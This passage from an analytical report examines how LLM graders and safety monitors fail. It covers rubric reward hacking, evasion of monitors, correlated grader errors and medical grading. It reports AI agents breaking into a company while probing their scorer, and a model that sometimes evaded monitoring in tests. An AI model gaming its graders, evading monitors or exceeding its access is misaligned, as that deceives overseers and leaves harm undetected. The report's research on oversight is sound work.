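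Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to choose a stopping point without the panel. They had the policy model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability the model assigned to those answers with the rubric hidden. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training score kept rising until the end or close to it. Stopping at the right point avoids the later losses but does not correct what the model has already learned.

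### When the rubric rewards worse answers

The stronger grader did not solve the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. It rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a 7-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall.

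Most of the rubric weight (90.2%) went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to errors or other things it should avoid. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. A longer answer can meet more of the content criteria, but each extra claim could be wrong. The researchers describe this as a correlation because they did not train with a more balanced rubric. The instructions for judging without a rubric also favoured brevity somewhat, since under them a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer.

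*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum usually used to turn a grader's verdicts on the criteria into a reward. If a rubric has twenty equally weighted criteria and one of them is decisive, missing it lowers the reward by 5% of the maximum, and meeting any trivial criterion makes up the difference. A policy model that struggles with the decisive criterion can therefore still score well by meeting easy ones.

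Before training, the researchers checked this incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical questions. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

They then trained Qwen3-4B and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria of the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer gets the main decision right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training grader, scored both. On a test set that physicians had labelled, its agreement with them was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65.

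| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum, plus a criterion on relevance | 34.2 | 33.7 |
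| ProRubric, plus a criterion on relevance | 43.1 | 35.3 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. The same model scored both, so they didn't move in opposite directions because of a difference between graders. Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped.

### How well the repairs held

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a fix called ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the credit if the answer does something specified as unacceptable.

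Grouping makes the value of meeting an easy criterion depend on whether the answer also meets the others in its group, so the reward favours completing a group over collecting scattered easy points. If three criteria each carry 5% of the total weight, then under a weighted sum, always meeting one of them adds 5 points to the expected reward, compared with never meeting it. When the three are grouped, it adds 15 points multiplied by the chance that the answer meets the other two, assuming the criteria are independent. That gain is 3.75 points if the model meets each of the other two half the time, and about 12 points if it meets each 90% of the time.

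ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness and also improved coverage, but appropriateness remained 17 points below where it had started. Points from different groups still add up, so the model could gain by adding material, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Asking the grader for one overall score worked about as well in this test and required no grouping. A penalty for moving away from the starting model brought appropriateness back to 49.3 at its strongest setting, but coverage rose only to 28.4. As in 2022, the penalty helped mainly by preventing the model from learning much.

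The last two rows of the table complicate the paper's claim that adding up the criteria is the cause. The researchers added one criterion that required the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This alone recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as the 8.9 from grouping the original criteria. They don't count it as part of their method because it overlaps closely with what the physicians' criteria check. But the gain suggests that the original rubrics lacked something important, in addition to combining their criteria badly.

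In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find missing or vague criteria before training begins. In one of their examples, a rubric for the capital of France checks only whether the answer names Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. In their method, one model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. A second model, which does not see the rubric, confirms that the failure is real and serious. A third revises the rubric until the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision has kept the other valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

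The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired ones and 74.0% for the best competing method. The repairs hardly changed the number of criteria. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described possible weaknesses instead of writing an actual bad answer.

The evidence that repairing rubrics reduces reward hacking is weaker, and Yang and colleagues call it indirect. They trained three policy models with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, and repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% with repaired ones. However, GPT-4.1, which is from the same family as the training grader, judged these benchmarks. The study also did not track both the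 training score and an independent measure of quality during training, so it cannot show whether the two diverged.

### Which fault did more damage

Which of the two faults does more harm depends on how good the grader is. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, scores from judges without a rubric give an estimate of the combined harm from both faults. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31. The better grader reduced the decline by 58% in medicine and 81% in science, which suggests that misjudged criteria caused most of the harm when the grader was weak.

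The problems that remained under the stronger grader probably came mostly from the rubrics, since a panel that applied them carefully still preferred the worse answers. Some misjudgment remained too, so the division between rubric and grader faults is only approximate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found faults mainly in the rubric. Changing how the criteria counted, or adding a criterion, helped even with the same grader.

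Training on rubric grades does not always make answers worse. The same study found that appropriateness, measured with four general criteria, fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The science result depends on the judge. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared whole answers without a rubric, it preferred the trained model's science answers in 262 of 300 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the trained model's answers in 15 pairs and the untrained model's in 151, with no clear preference in the rest. Without human judgments of the science answers, it is hard to say whether training made them worse.

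### Why later checks may miss the damage

A developer who trains a model against one grader may later check the result with a similar grader, which is likely to share some of the faults that training has exploited. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers, but by only 8.2 points when the same answers were graded by Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training grader. Before training, Doubao-lite accepted 27.5% of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected. After training, that share was between 44% and 46%.

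A grader from another family can also reward the learned behaviour if it happens to share the preference. In the planted-fault experiment, the model that learned self-praise in the instruction tasks did much worse on IFBench. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, it scored 10.5, while the model trained without the fault scored 8.5.

Changing the grader does not help if the rubric is flawed. The three panel models had no part in training, yet they rated the trained medical model favorably when they used the same kind of rubric. Their ratings showed the loss of quality only when they judged the answers without that kind of rubric. A check can therefore miss the damage if it shares the training grader's biases or the training rubric's omissions.

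Training exposes these weaknesses by chance, but a capable agent might also look for them deliberately. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a July test seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked.

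## When the grader decides whether an output is safe

When a grader checks outputs for safety, its verdict often determines whether a person ever sees them. People can read only a small share of what a model produces, and the grader chooses most of that share. The outputs most worth catching may be the ones that an attacker or a training process has shaped to get past the grader. If all of this is true, harmful outputs can go unread while the overseers' usual metrics barely change.

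### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe. The grader misses 10% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Now suppose the unsafe outputs are written in a way that makes the grader miss 60% of them.

| | Ordinary unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs shaped to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs missed | 10 | 60 |
| Unsafe outputs flagged | 90 | 40 |
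| Safe outputs wrongly flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Total flags for people to read | 585 | 535 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15.4% | 7.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.95% | 94.45% |

Six times as many unsafe outputs get through, but accuracy falls by only half a percentage point because 1% of outputs are unsafe. Reviewers who read only the flagged outputs would see fewer of them, and fewer real problems, and could easily conclude that the model had become safer.

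The change is clear in the false acceptance rate, which rises from 10% to 60%. But to calculate that rate, someone has to find the unsafe outputs that the grader passed. Reviewers can look for them by reading a random sample of unflagged outputs. With a sample of 200, the chance of finding at least one unsafe output is 19% when the false acceptance rate is 10%, and 72% when it is 60%. To raise the 72% to 95%, reviewers would have to read about 460 unflagged outputs, nearly doubling their work. If unsafe outputs were a hundred times rarer, a sample of that size would usually contain none.

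### What reaches a person

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face, describes a monitoring system in which automated stages determine what people see. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm.

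OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors, even when detectors that need little computation do the first check. Working in stages also means that the investigators may never examine something the detectors miss. However, the detectors are not LLM graders, so wording that persuades a grader may have no effect on them.

Sometimes oversight fails because no monitor is running. Before August, OpenAI concentrated on monitoring its highest-risk runs and did not monitor all training and use of models with tools. OpenAI later said that, based on retrospective testing, it believed the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, OpenAI had the safeguards but had not applied them where they were needed, and better graders alone would not have helped.

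A grader may also apply a built-in definition of safety instead of the developer's. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders and found that they were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their built-in assumptions. A more lenient policy did flip many verdicts in the experiment described earlier, but a developer who rewrites a policy can't assume that the grader's flags will change to match.

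### Are the worst outputs the likeliest to pass?

Unsafe outputs can be hard to catch because someone disguised them, because training against a grader rewarded whatever the grader missed, or because the model itself is trying to avoid detection. Harm can also be inconspicuous without any of these causes. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict that a series of actions will end in harm, found that monitors did worse as the harm in individual steps became harder to see. The monitors' reasoning errors included judging each step in isolation and trusting procedures because they looked official. These results don't show that the most serious harm is usually subtle.

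Some evidence suggests that recent models can take monitoring into account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests. Much of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring. These tests show what Astra can do under pressure, but they are a poor guide to how often it would evade monitoring in ordinary use.

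OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is some evidence that Astra behaves better, but the monitor may instead have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 200 tasks and the monitor caught 80% of the cases, giving 160 flags. Astra would get 80 flags if it misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved in 200 and the monitor caught only 40%.

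OpenAI supports its case with a new set of alignment tests as well as the flags. Six days after publishing the system card, it added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic makes a similarly limited claim, that Claude Opus 5 is its most aligned model to date on its "automated behavioral audit". Such a score can show improvement over earlier models on that audit, but it cannot reveal faults that the audit's scoring misses.

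### When graders see harm that isn't there

A safety grader can also wrongly flag harmless outputs. This matters most when researchers use the grader to measure how often attacks on a model succeed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four graders built to recognise harmful responses: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. None is a current frontier model.

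The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tried five ways of getting a harmful response, from asking directly to running automated attacks. The researchers and hired labellers then rated 6,642 responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of their verdicts on whether a response was harmful.

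For the main comparison, the team balanced the data so that half of the responses were harmful and guessing would score 50%. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and on 58% of Gemma-27B's. The paper gives the average accuracy of all four graders as 57% in its text and 53% in a caption. Changing how readily a grader flags responses would not fix this low accuracy. Given a random harmful response and a random harmless one from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored the harmful one higher between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

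The paper attributes the low accuracy to differences between the outputs developers use to validate graders and the outputs graders have to judge in attack tests. Attacks can distort the wording of a response, and each model under attack has its own style. Some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are also harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence. These differences interact, so the same attack may produce outputs that are hard to judge on one model and easier to judge on another. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Know Thy Judge* that good results on standard tests can give false confidence in a safety grader.

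The near-chance accuracy comes from an unusually hard set of responses and does not apply to ordinary outputs. To avoid using up the labelling budget on obvious refusals, the researchers auditing the graders had to use another grader, StrongREJECT, to select what people read. People labelled only the responses it had flagged as harmful, so every harmless response in the data was one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The study also could not measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody read the ones it passed.

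Most of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong. People rated 5,205 of the flagged responses harmless and 1,437 harmful, so only 22% of the flags were right. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.)

Errors of this kind can make an attack look more successful than it is. Researchers commonly count an attack as successful if a grader flags any of the attack's responses, so collecting more responses gives more chances for a false alarm. An attack called Best-of-N, which can collect up to 10,000 responses to a request, had the highest success rate in the paper's opening example. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed, Best-of-N had the lowest. This correction can only lower a success rate, because it removes false alarms but does not add harmful responses that the grader missed.

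Grader errors also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each give a harmful response to 10% of requests, and a grader catches 90% of these. If it wrongly flags 5% of the first model's harmless responses and 20% of the second's because of a difference in style, the measured rates will be 13.5% and 27%, so the second model will look twice as dangerous even though the two are equally safe.

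The definition of harm can change which model looks safer, even if the grader makes no errors. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to separate full from partial compliance with harmful requests. They chose it as the grader partly because it was neither the attacker nor one of the models tested. In the same 200 runs against Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded 27% of the time if only full compliance counted and 83% if partial compliance counted too. Gemini 3 Flash was about as safe as GPT-4o (28%) and safer than Qwen3-Omni (34%) when only full compliance counted, but less safe than both (73% and 79%) when partial compliance was included.

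### Why a second grader may miss the same output

Like the panels described earlier, safety graders tend to share errors, so a second grader may miss the same outputs as the first. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, almost all the graders sometimes gave the same wrong judgment. On responses that every other grader had misjudged, the remaining grader's accuracy was as low as 17%, far below chance.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. They call it CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

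CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question. Expected agreement is what that probability would be if two models with the same accuracies chose independently. If the models are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and every question has *k* options, expected agreement equals *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*k* − 1). A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher values mean their mistakes are more alike.

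Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Each model gets 80 right, and they are both right on 72 questions and both wrong on 12. Expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they choose the same wrong option on all 12, observed agreement is 0.84 and CAPA is 0.54. If they always choose different wrong options, observed agreement is 0.72 and CAPA is 0.19. A measure based only on whether each model was right or wrong would give both cases the same score.

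The team had nine graders mark answers from 39 models without reference answers, then compared the marks with each model's similarity to the grader, as measured by CAPA. Graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was deserved, because the more similar models were often more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

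Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this pattern. However, the comparison used only multiple-choice questions, and the correlation doesn't establish a cause. To test the cause, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

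*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a different measure. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for shared developers. Using one model's answers to mark the others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grading model accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose right answers were sometimes marked wrong.

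Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 300 pairs from a safety dataset. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, so the three provided about as much information as 1.37 independent graders. Their average accuracy was 71%, but their majority vote was only 68% accurate. On 400 pairs from a more general test, the majority vote was slightly more accurate than the average grader (93.3% versus 92%), but it required three times as many calls.

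Adding weaker models made the errors more varied. A panel of eleven combined the three frontier models with three Gemini models and five small open ones. It was right on 71.3% of the safety pairs, which beat the vote of the three frontier models but only matched their average accuracy when used individually.

Some of these shared errors may come from disputed human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar result with rubrics when they compared LLM graders with decision models, which are cheaper and faster systems that vendors offer for this kind of judgment. The two kinds of grader made correlated errors, and the LLM graders repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they used more reasoning effort. Rao and Callison-Burch list disagreement among human raters as one possible reason.

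A check that works differently can help more than another grader. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models acted as safety monitors and decided whether to block an action. In the clearest version of the test, the only sign of trouble was a value of the wrong type for its field. The models averaged 60.9% accuracy, not far above chance, while a 20-line program that checked the type was always right. Adding one sentence that told the models to check the type raised their accuracy above 99%, so they were able to check it but did not do so unprompted. The program catches only the fault it was written to find.

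### When several layers fail together

A laboratory can reply that graders are one layer among several. OpenAI's August document lists monitoring to detect bad behaviour, alignment to make it less likely, and security measures to limit what a model can reach. If a fooled grader misses an attempt to connect to the internet, a closed network connection still blocks the attempt, so the grader's mistake causes no harm.

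An extra layer helps less the more often it fails on outputs that got past the others. In the example of 10,000 outputs, the grader missed 60 of the 100 unsafe ones. Suppose a second layer stops 80 of the 100. If its failures are unrelated to the grader's, 12 unsafe outputs get past both, and a third layer like it would reduce that to two or three. But if the 20 outputs it misses are all among the 60 the grader missed, all 20 get past both, and a third layer that misses the same 20 would stop none of them.

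Such overlap could arise from OpenAI's plans. The company is improving its reward models so that training discourages unsafe behaviour, and it cites monitoring flags as evidence that Astra is better aligned. If the monitor shares the training graders' blind spots, it will miss the unsafe behaviour they failed to correct, and the model will look better aligned than it is. OpenAI also analysed another possible overlap and found that accidentally grading models' reasoning during training had not made that reasoning harder to monitor. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis.

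Security measures are more independent, because a closed network connection does not depend on a model's judgment. But OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. It argues that this will let its safeguards keep pace with more capable systems. Relying on models could also give the security layer some of the same blind spots as the monitors, if the models behind both make similar mistakes.

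False alarms can weaken several layers at once. In the example's ordinary case, about 85% of the flags are false alarms, and each one takes up a reviewer's time or stops a task that should have continued. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its safeguards may sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Staff who face too many interruptions may set the monitor to flag less or stop reading the flags carefully. Adding an opposing advocate would probably increase the number of false alarms, given how much good work it led graders to reject.

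Layers that restrict a model's actions also do little when the text itself is harmful. Isolation that keeps an agent from reaching another company's servers cannot stop a chatbot from giving a user dangerous advice. If the model does not refuse, a grader may be the last check before the user reads the answer.

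## Why such attacks are studied in medicine

A chatbot's answer to a health question can do harm as soon as someone follows it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT health questions in early 2026. Doctors can check almost none of those answers, so developers use LLM graders to judge the quality and safety of medical models. Researchers have several reasons to study grader errors in this field, some stronger than others.

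### A tenfold dosing error

Small errors in medicine can do serious harm, and a grader can miss one in an otherwise excellent answer. Suppose the parent of a 12 kg child with a fever asks how much paracetamol to give. At 15 mg per kilogram, a single dose is 180 mg. A chatbot writes 600 clear, kind and otherwise correct words about fever, fluids and warning signs, but halfway through it gives the dose as 1,800 mg, nearly twice what an adult would normally take at once.

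A careful grader has to find the child's weight in the question and the dose in the answer, then work out the correct dose. The grader can find the error with arithmetic if the answer also mentions the rule of 15 mg per kilogram, but if it gives only the total dose, the grader has to already know the dosing rule for that drug.

Now suppose the grader uses a 40-point rubric with no criterion for giving the correct dose. The rubric gives 10 points for listing signs that need urgent care, 8 for warning against other products that contain paracetamol, 6 for explaining that the dose depends on weight, 6 for advice on fluids, 5 for explaining that most fevers are harmless, and 5 for plain language. The long answer meets all six criteria and earns 40 points. A second chatbot earns 21 points with three plain sentences that give the right dose, explain that it depends on weight, and list the urgent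 signs.

| Rubric | Long answer, 1,800 mg | Short answer, 180 mg |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion on the dose | 40/40 = 100% | 21/40 = 53% |
| Adds 10 points for a correct dose | 40/50 = 80% | 31/50 = 62% |
| Also subtracts 10 points for a dangerous dose | 30/50 = 60% | 31/50 = 62% |

With the original rubric, the dangerous answer gets full marks even though the grader has judged every criterion correctly. Adding both dosing criteria at the rubric's heaviest weight only gives the two answers equal scores. To fail the dangerous answer, the rubric would need a rule that a dangerous error cancels the other points, like the failure clauses in ProRubric.

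Reliable graders matter in medicine because errors can cause grave harm. That risk does not make medical graders easier to fool, but it does make the usual measures less informative, because kappa gives a missed overdose the same weight as a missed remark about fluids.

### Clinicians' time

Medical developers also delegate grading because doctors have little time for it. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 health conversations and 1,022 grading criteria to Japanese practice. The team budgeted an hour of physicians' time for each case, or about 80 hours in total. A specialist had 30 minutes to revise the case, and two reviewers had 15 minutes each to check it and grade one response.

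They then tested 18 models, collecting three responses to each conversation from every model, which gave 4,266 responses and more than 55,000 verdicts. At 15 minutes per response, one physician would have needed over 1,000 hours to read them all once, so an LLM did the grading instead.

LLM graders have become common in medicine. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 that used them on healthcare tasks. Older automatic measures are a poor substitute for experts because they compare wording rather than assess medical correctness. In studies that checked the LLM grader against experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely between tasks.

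Medicine is not the only field with a shortage of experts. Lawyers' time is also expensive, and the legal rubrics in the sharding experiments raised the same problem.

### How HealthBench grading works

Much of the research on medical graders builds on HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Physicians wrote the criteria for particular conversations, assigning positive points to those that describe something the answer should contain and negative points to those that describe an error. A response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points, as in the paracetamol example.

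OpenAI's official grading prompt covers one criterion at a time. Hisada and colleagues translated it into Japanese and kept that format. Each call contained the conversation, the response and a single criterion with its points, and the grader returned "met" or "not met". Because the grader makes only one decision per call, a long rubric can't overload it. Separate calls may matter little for a short rubric, since the stronger Claude models lost little or no performance when they answered 22 questions about a clinical trial at once.

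Separate calls do not help a grader catch an error that no criterion mentions. Hisada and colleagues caution that comparing a grader's verdicts with physicians' verdicts shows how well the grader applies the criteria, but not whether it would notice a false claim that nobody anticipated.

The original HealthBench grader is GPT-4.1. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that the grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement ranged from 55% to 75% in both comparisons and that the grader's macro-F1 was 0.709.

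HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor, has 525 tasks written by physicians, covering consultation, research and writing. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, name GPT-5.4 as its official grader and give its scoring formula:

adjusted score = rubric score − 0.0147 × (length − 2,000) / 500

With the length adjustment, an answer of 5,000 characters loses 8.8 points out of 100, and one shorter than 2,000 characters gains a little. Answers therefore gain less from collecting points by writing more. The adjustment would not fix the paracetamol rubric, where the dangerous answer leads by 47 points beforehand and would still lead by a wide margin afterwards.

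The choice of grader also changes the scores. *MedPsy* (2026) reports HealthBench results from three graders. CompassJudger-2-32B consistently gave the highest scores and GPT-OSS-120B the lowest, but the ranking of the models barely changed between graders. Developers can therefore compare models' scores only when they come from the same grader.

Physicians' criteria are not always right either. When Hisada and colleagues revised their 79 cases, more than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication. A grader that follows such criteria exactly will give the wrong score.

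### How much the expert labels can settle

Medicine has unusually large collections of expert verdicts, which can be used to check a grader. HealthBench includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether a response meets a specific criterion. But when two or more physicians judged the same case, they disagreed 22.5% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas examined why physicians disagreed. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few harsh or lenient ones would not help much. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But missing context and ambiguity accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of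 the variation remained unexplained.

When physicians disagree about an answer, nobody can say with confidence that the grader is wrong. But any doctor who notices that an answer recommends an overdose will reject it. Expert labels are therefore more useful for testing whether a grader catches clear errors than for ranking graders that differ by a few points.

A study can also make a grader look better than the experts by comparing the two with different labels. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine LLM graders mark short answers to exam-style questions, with the reference answer in view. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, the average kappa between two physicians was 0.612. The average rose to 0.709 when each physician was compared with the majority of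 the other nine, because a majority evens out individual differences. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten. This was slightly below the physicians' 0.709, but the grader would have seemed well ahead if the study had compared the physicians only with each other.

Hisada and colleagues made that second kind of comparison. Their main grader, Qwen3.8-27B, reached a kappa of 0.70 against verdicts that a group including physicians had settled after discussion, while the physicians' kappa with each other was 0.51. All nine graders in their test scored above the physicians on a related measure. The authors attribute this to how the final verdicts resolved individual differences, and it is not evidence that the graders are better than doctors.

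High average agreement can also hide unstable verdicts. When the same grader judged the same responses twice against identically worded criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed, though its overall agreement with physicians was nearly the same in three runs.

### Graders that almost never abstain

Philipp and colleagues let physicians and LLM graders abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two graders that agreed best with the physicians, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. Five of the other seven graders abstained on about 0.5% of answers or less.

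A low abstention rate is not a fault in itself, since a grader that judges hard answers correctly has no need to abstain. But the reported kappa leaves out abstentions, so it can't show whether a grader abstains on the answers a doctor should review. A developer who plans to send only the uncertain cases to clinicians would get none from the two best graders.

The study also found that four of five graders graded their own answers more leniently than graders from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The exception, Qwen3-4B, graded its own answers more strictly, by 4 points. A majority vote of five graders had the same kappa, to two decimal places, as Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the team had picked the combination that did best on those same questions.

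These were answers to fill-in-the-gap questions, where one term or number is usually enough. In a long answer, the grader would also have to find the relevant passage.

### Missing content and plausible mistakes

Good medical answers tend to be long, and omissions can be dangerous. In the Japanese benchmark, 442 of the 1,022 criteria concern completeness, and most of the severe penalties came from those criteria. Over the whole benchmark, the leading commercial models incurred 34 to 42 penalties of 8 to 10 points, while smaller models incurred 74 to 95.

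Omissions seem harder for graders to judge than false statements. Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges*, had five open models grade 1,080 answers to questions from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website. Three annotators with medical or public-health training had labelled each answer. The graders received no reference answer and judged eight qualities in one pass.

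| Quality | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 98% | 95%, 99% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 95% | 93%, 97% |
| Likelihood of harm | 79% | 57%, 93% |
| Extent of possible harm | 70% | 41%, 91% |
| Missing content | 68% | 13%, 89% |
| Empathy | 49% | 30%, 61% |

The highest figures are weak evidence that the graders can catch serious faults, because few of the answers had any, as the authors acknowledge. The average for missing content is also much lower because of one grader, Mixtral, which was right only 13% of the time while the others scored between 79% and 89%.

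Medical training did not reliably help. OpenBioLLM, a version of Llama 3 70B fine-tuned for medicine, was better than the original at noticing missing content (89% versus 79%) but much worse at judging the extent of harm (57% versus 91%).

Another reason to study these attacks in medicine is that fluent medical language is easy to mistake for competence. The review by Li and colleagues lists a preference for fluent but weak reasoning as a known bias of LLM graders. Diekmann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which LLM graders agreed with experts on 60–64% of medical judgments but with laypeople on 80%. The experts agreed with each other on 72–75%. The graders may therefore have judged the answers more like laypeople than like experts.

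### Attacks aimed at the grader

Diekmann and colleagues tested this weakness by having ChatGPT write 35 answers that contradicted the scientific consensus but sounded plausible, with errors such as calling a parasitic infection viral or recommending the wrong kind of drug. The graders caught all but one, which falsely claimed that people can catch Kyasanur Forest disease, a tick-borne infection, from unpasteurised milk. Several better-known diseases do spread that way.

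This is better than the argument about fluent language would predict. The same models also recognised that most of the ordinary answers agreed with the consensus, so they were not simply rejecting everything. But the sample is small, and a grader that misses 10% of such answers would still catch at least 34 out of 35 about one time in eight. ChatGPT also wrote each answer without testing it on the graders first, so the test had no equivalent of choosing the best of eight versions. And the false claim was often the main point of the answer, whereas the wrong dose in the paracetamol example is one number among 600 words.

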